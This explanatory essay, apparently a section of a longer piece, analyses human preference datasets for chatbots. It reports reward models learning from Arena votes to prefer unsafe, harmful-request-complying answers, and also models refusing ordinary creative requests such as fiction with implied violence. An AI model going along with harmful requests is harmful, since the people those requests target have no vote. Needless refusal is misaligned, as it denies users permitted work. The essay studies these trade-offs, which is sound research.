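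To make it readable, they trained a sparse autoencoder on each dataset. This is a small neural network that compresses each list of differences into 32 numbers and then rebuilds the list from them. On average, only about four of the 32 can be nonzero, so the network does best if each number stands for a difference that recurs in many pairs, such as one response using emojis and the other not. These 32 numbers are the features, and a feature's sign shows which response has more of it. Allowing 128 features didn't improve predictions and mostly added near-duplicates, although in Community Alignment it raised the number of distinct features from 24 to 72. The 32 features therefore summarize the main differences and leave some out.

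To name each feature, GPT-5 read five pairs in which the feature was strong and described what set the responses apart. It did this five times per feature, with different pairs each time. A smaller model then used each description to label 300 other pairs, and the researchers kept the description whose labels best matched the feature's values. They dropped a feature if even its best description showed no statistically reliable match. On average, about 20 of the 32 features in a dataset survived. The average correlation between labels and values was only 0.33, so the descriptions are rough.

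The last step brings in people's choices. For each feature, the researchers fitted

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(α + β × z + γ × ℓ)))

where z is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in word count, and α, β and γ are numbers that the fit has to find. Like LMSYS's style control, this formula adjusts for length, but it doesn't adjust for which models wrote the answers.

Movva and colleagues report each result as the change in response A's win rate when A, rather than B, has more of a feature. Because the order of the responses is random, a change of −31 percentage points means that the response with more of the feature wins about 34.5% of the time.

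One test of the features was how well they predicted people's choices. The score was how often a randomly chosen comparison that response A won was given a higher predicted chance of A winning than a randomly chosen comparison that A lost, so guessing would score 0.5. Averaged over five datasets, the features scored 0.672 and a reward model trained on the same data scored 0.766. The features achieved 93% of the reward model's improvement over guessing in Arena and 77% in PRISM, but only 30% in HH-RLHF. The list of features for HH-RLHF therefore leaves out most of what decides a comparison in that dataset.

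The researchers also compared the features with annotators' written explanations in Community Alignment, which the method does not use. In 60.4% of 5,000 cases, the annotator's explanation mentioned at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33.3% for features picked at random from the inactive ones. Three outside machine-learning researchers reviewed 47 features that predicted choices. By majority opinion, they judged all 47 clear and 41 helpful for understanding what people prefer.

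### What the answers let people choose

The autoencoder uses no votes, so a developer can run it on a new set of candidate responses to see which preferences are measurable before paying anyone to judge the responses.

Many of the features in PRISM concern whether a model engages with the question at all. People preferred a response with several informative sentences over a refusal or brief acknowledgement by 44 points. Another feature is whether a response discusses abortion or avoids it. People disliked answers that declined to express an opinion on a controversial topic (−14), but they also disliked answers that asserted a definite opinion (−8), which suggests they wanted a balanced discussion.

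Community Alignment's features describe the content of the advice, such as whether a response recommends luxury or thrift, stresses tradition, suggests technology or dwells on social problems. Annotators showed a 17-point preference for traditional, cautious choices that respect authority. This fits the five-country survey, in which many people chose traditional answers when they had the option.

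Both teams asked participants for conversations about things that mattered to them, so Movva and colleagues attribute the contrast to how each team generated answers. PRISM used 21 models, while Community Alignment used negatively-correlated sampling from one. But PRISM's team also asked for conversations about controversies, and Community Alignment's preset prompts left out politics. This difference in prompts alone could explain why abortion and the Israel–Palestine conflict appear as features only in PRISM.

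### Preferences that reverse

Each dataset has its own autoencoder, so the researchers couldn't compare features directly. They picked 12 general features and had a language model mark them in 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets. These were Arena, HH-RLHF, PRISM, Community Alignment and a set of comments on Reddit posts, where the comment with more upvotes counts as the preferred answer.

Direct, concrete answers and structured formatting did well across the datasets. On tone, Reddit and Arena often differed from the other three datasets. Flippant jokes made an answer more likely to be preferred on Reddit and Arena but less likely in HH-RLHF. Arena's voters liked an informal, expressive tone, but PRISM's participants disliked it the most of the 12 features. Reddit users favoured critical comments that stressed harms, but Community Alignment's annotators did not.

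The separate feature lists show the conflict over refusals. The table includes PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about safety from Peking University.

| Dataset | The answer… | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| Arena | avoids sexual roleplay or descriptions | −14 | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 | 9% |
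| HH-RLHF | has a neutral tone without profanity | +14 | 11% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | fulfils a harmful request | −34 | 27% |
| PRISM | has a neutral, formal tone | +9 | 10% |
| Reddit | uses informal language or slang | +7 | 10% |

Arena's figure of −31 implies that refusals win about a third of the time, whereas Feedback Forensics found that voters chose them about one time in eight. The autoencoder's feature is probably less precise. It is active in 16% of Arena's pairs, but a language model detected an explicit refusal in only 8.8%, so at least about 45% of the pairs behind the figure contain no explicit refusal.

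Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, used a classifier trained on 3,500 hand-labelled examples to sort the answers in 49,938 single-turn Arena battles. Refusals on ethical grounds won 8% of the time, lost 51% and tied the rest. Leaving out ties, they won about 14%. With ties included, refusals for technical reasons, such as having no access to current prices, won 16% of the time, and ordinary answers won 36%. Answers that raised an ethical concern but still did the task won 38%, so voters did not object to ethical concerns as such.

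These are still correlations. People who ask for forbidden things may vote differently from everyone else, and the models that refuse most may be worse in other ways. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) avoids much of this problem by using the randomness in how models write. The same model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers nearly the same prompt, so the paper can compare what users do next. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and conversation source with precise estimates, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. The other six showed no clear effect. Refusals seem to put people off, though not with every model or every group of users.

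### Different people or different questions?

HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena don't directly contradict each other on refusals, because their annotators answered different questions. Arena's voters chose the response they liked better. In part of HH-RLHF, annotators picked the more harmful response, and the other one is marked as the winner in the released data, although the annotators never said that they would rather receive a refusal. An Arena voter who enjoyed a violent story might well have labelled it the more harmful response if Anthropic had asked.

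The prompts differ too. People go to Reddit partly for entertainment, and a joke that suits a thread there could be unwelcome in a PRISM conversation about someone's religion. As with politeness, the data don't show whether preferences differ because of people's tastes or because of the topics. The features also come from the responses alone. Adding information about how each response relates to its prompt made little difference in most datasets but noticeably improved predictions for HH-RLHF, where the same reply may be right for one prompt and wrong for another.

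The directions of these effects are more comparable across datasets than their sizes. For PRISM, Movva and colleagues compared only the highest-rated and lowest-rated answers. For Reddit, they required the winning comment to have at least twice as many upvotes as the losing one. Both choices remove close contests, which tends to make preferences look stronger.

They also removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding questions, because embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is right. They kept only English data, which excludes much of Community Alignment. The contradictions therefore concern open-ended conversation in English, and a developer training a coding assistant may never encounter them.

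### What happens in a mixture

Developers often combine several preference datasets, as NVIDIA does. Movva and colleagues warn that conflicting preferences in such a mixture may cancel out or change the model in unexpected ways.

Refusals win about 34.5% of the time in Arena, and refusals of violent or illegal requests win about 57% of the time in HH-RLHF. In a mixture with equal numbers of these pairs from each dataset, refusals would win about 46% of the time. A reward model that ignored the prompt would learn to score refusals slightly lower than other responses, which matches neither dataset. With twice as many pairs from Arena, the figure would fall to about 42%, so the model's scores for refusals would depend on how many comparisons each organisation happened to publish.

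However, reward models also read the prompt. If the harmful requests in the two datasets look different enough, a model can fit both by learning to favour refusals for one kind and penalise them for the other. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) examined a similar conflict inside HH-RLHF, between the half that rewards helpfulness and the half that rewards harmlessness. Fewer than 1% of the prompts appeared in both halves, and no pair had opposite labels, so the halves conflict mainly because they contain different requests.

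A low training loss does not prove that a mixture of datasets is harmless. Problems arise with new prompts that resemble both sources, such as a story whose villain explains how to break into a house. The data contain no agreed rule for such cases, so the model will extend one pattern or the other. A developer who wants a particular rule has to add examples of it or change the labels.

### Reversing a thousand votes

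Movva and colleagues considered three of the five features with the largest effects in Arena potentially unsafe, and they cite an earlier study in which training on Arena's data had made models less safe. They ranked Arena's pairs by the strength of the refusal feature and swapped the winner and loser in up to 1,000 of the strongest, so that the refusal won. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on the altered data and tested it on RewardBench 2.

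Trained on the original labels, the reward model chose the right answer to 8.9% of the safety questions, where guessing would have scored 25%. It had learned to prefer unsafe answers. Reversing 1,000 labels raised its accuracy on these questions to 46.2%. Results on the rest of the test, including mathematics and following instructions, stayed within the margin of error.

The two Arena releases used in the study contain about 240,000 comparisons before filtering, so a small share of the votes made a large difference. The altered pairs were those that most clearly set a refusal against a compliant answer, and each reversal removed a vote for compliance and added one against it. The retrained model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong. The researchers did not use it to tune a language model, and they did not separately report how often it favours refusing harmless requests.

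The same 1,000 reversals also rearranged the leaderboard. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, while Llama 4 Maverick fell five places. On Arena's usual scale, a 112-point lead means winning about 66% of battles. Sixteen of 30 models moved by at least 50 points.

*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts Arena's prompts into a tree of increasingly specific skills and ranks 64 models on each branch. On a branch about ethical and sensitive communication, the small models Zephyr-7B and Alpaca 13B ranked well above GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. Many of the prompts there were toxic requests, and voters tended to prefer the models that complied.

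Written feedback has this problem too. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for praise and complaints in the messages people send to chatbots. The prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and when the researchers read them, they found users praising models for not refusing improper requests. Refusals were no more common before complaints than before praise. Some people may leave after a refusal instead of complaining, as Kireyev's results suggest.

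### Who decides that a vote is wrong?

Arena's voters apparently meant their choices, so reversing their labels would not just be correcting misclicks. Their dislike of answers that avoid sexual content remained just as strong after the researchers removed every pair with an explicit refusal, so annoyance at being refused does not fully explain it.

The examples on which the refusal feature is strongest include a story that hints at a sexual relationship between a woman and her dog, an interview with a plane-crash survivor who seems to have eaten the other passengers, and a cartoon script about a character's flatulence. A model declined to write the interview because it "involves implied harmful acts", although implied cannibalism is fairly common in published fiction. Swapping labels based on the strength of this one feature treats all three refusals as correct.

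Pasch found that Arena's voters penalised ethical refusals less when a moderation tool had flagged the prompt as sensitive, and when the refusal was detailed and addressed the request. A developer could use such a tool to reverse only votes on flagged prompts, but the tool's makers would then decide which votes were wrong.

An AI judge doesn't settle the matter either. *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) found that language models used as judges rated ethical refusals much more favourably than human users did, but found no such gap for technical refusals. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) points out that refusals reflect moral judgements that a model has learned or that its developers built in. A judge trained to refuse certain requests will probably approve when another model refuses them.

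Other ways of cleaning data use a reward model or a chosen target to judge which labels are useful. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) uses an independent reward model to flag pairs in which the rejected answer scores higher than the chosen one. This can catch careless labels, but a disagreement between a person and a reward model doesn't show which of them is mistaken. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) weights Arena's votes so that the resulting reward model does well on a particular target, such as expert prompts or science questions. Votes can lose influence this way without being reversed, and which ones count as useful depends on the target the developer picks.

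Someone has to decide what to do with the votes, because leaving them alone is also a choice, and in this case it produced a reward model that scored unsafe answers higher almost every time. A good reason not to leave the decision to the voters is that the person who asks for harmful instructions is often not the person who would be harmed, and the potential victim has no vote. This argument is strong for a bomb recipe but weak for a tasteless cartoon script. One advantage of Movva and colleagues' method is that it provides a written criterion and a list of the affected pairs, so other people can inspect the decision and object to parts of it.

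Relabelling a pair also can't teach a model to give a better answer than the two it contains. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), an experiment with 480 people, flat refusals drew the worst reactions of any way of declining, and partial compliance, which gives general information without usable details, drew the mildest. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training models to give as much help as is safe instead of choosing between complying and refusing. In a controlled comparison, this was as safe as training a model to refuse, and reviewers who weighed safety and helpfulness together were much more likely to prefer the result. If an Arena pair contains only a blunt refusal and a harmful story, it can't be used to measure a preference for a safe, partly helpful answer, whichever of the two is labelled better.

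### Why sustainability lost

Community Alignment's annotators marked down answers that emphasised sustainability by 34 points, one of the largest effects in the dataset. The examples suggest a simpler reason than indifference to the environment, which also seems unlikely because 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left.

One person asked for help building a website from scratch. The preferred answer began with the site's purpose and audience, while a rejected one began with the environmental impact of being online and recommended a host that runs on renewable energy. When another person asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, a rejected answer told them to rent or buy second-hand. The instruction to write responses with diverse values probably led Llama to bring up sustainability when nobody had asked about it.

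Movva and colleagues drew this conclusion from reading examples and did not test it separately. Measuring the effect on prompts where the environment is relevant, such as those about home heating, would be a firmer check. A reward model trained on these preferences may learn to penalise any mention of sustainability, even on those prompts. Something similar may already have happened with HH-RLHF, whose annotators disliked answers that expressed uncertainty or dodged the question (−14). An earlier study that Movva and colleagues cite found that training on this dataset makes models overconfident.

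The same caution applies to religion. Answers in Community Alignment that offered cultural or spiritual reflections instead of practical details lost by 25 points. Annotators may have disliked the spirituality, the lack of practical advice, or both, and the feature's description doesn't separate the two. Annotators' judgments of these answers also clearly differed with their politics, which the average doesn't show.

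### Lists or paragraphs

Because Community Alignment identifies its annotators, Movva and colleagues could test which preferences vary most from person to person. They gave each annotator a personal weight for a feature and assumed these weights follow a bell curve around the average. The width of the curve shows how much people differ on that feature.

Annotators disagreed most about formatting. The average weight for paragraphs instead of bulleted lists was −0.37, so most people preferred lists, but the standard deviation was 0.42, and no other feature had a standard deviation above 0.22. Zero is only 0.88 standard deviations above the average, and the researchers estimate that 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs. Formatting preferences varied with age, education and gender. Mentioning sustainability had an average weight of −0.28 and a standard deviation of 0.22, so by the same calculation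 about 10% of annotators would favour answers that mention it.

The researchers then adapted predictions to individuals using only the weight for paragraphs. They estimated general preferences from annotators who had judged few conversations. For each more active annotator, they learned a personal weight from 1 to 16 conversations, keeping it closer to the general weight when they had little evidence. This improved predictions for that person's other conversations by up to 1.1%. When few conversations were available, choosing those in which the two formats differed most helped.

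The gain is small, but the method lets a developer choose what to personalise. Someone who dislikes bullet points can get paragraphs without also getting answers that flatter their politics. The method also needs little data, because it estimates only one number per person. Eldagla and colleagues, who tried to learn a whole set of personal tastes from the same dataset, found almost no benefit.
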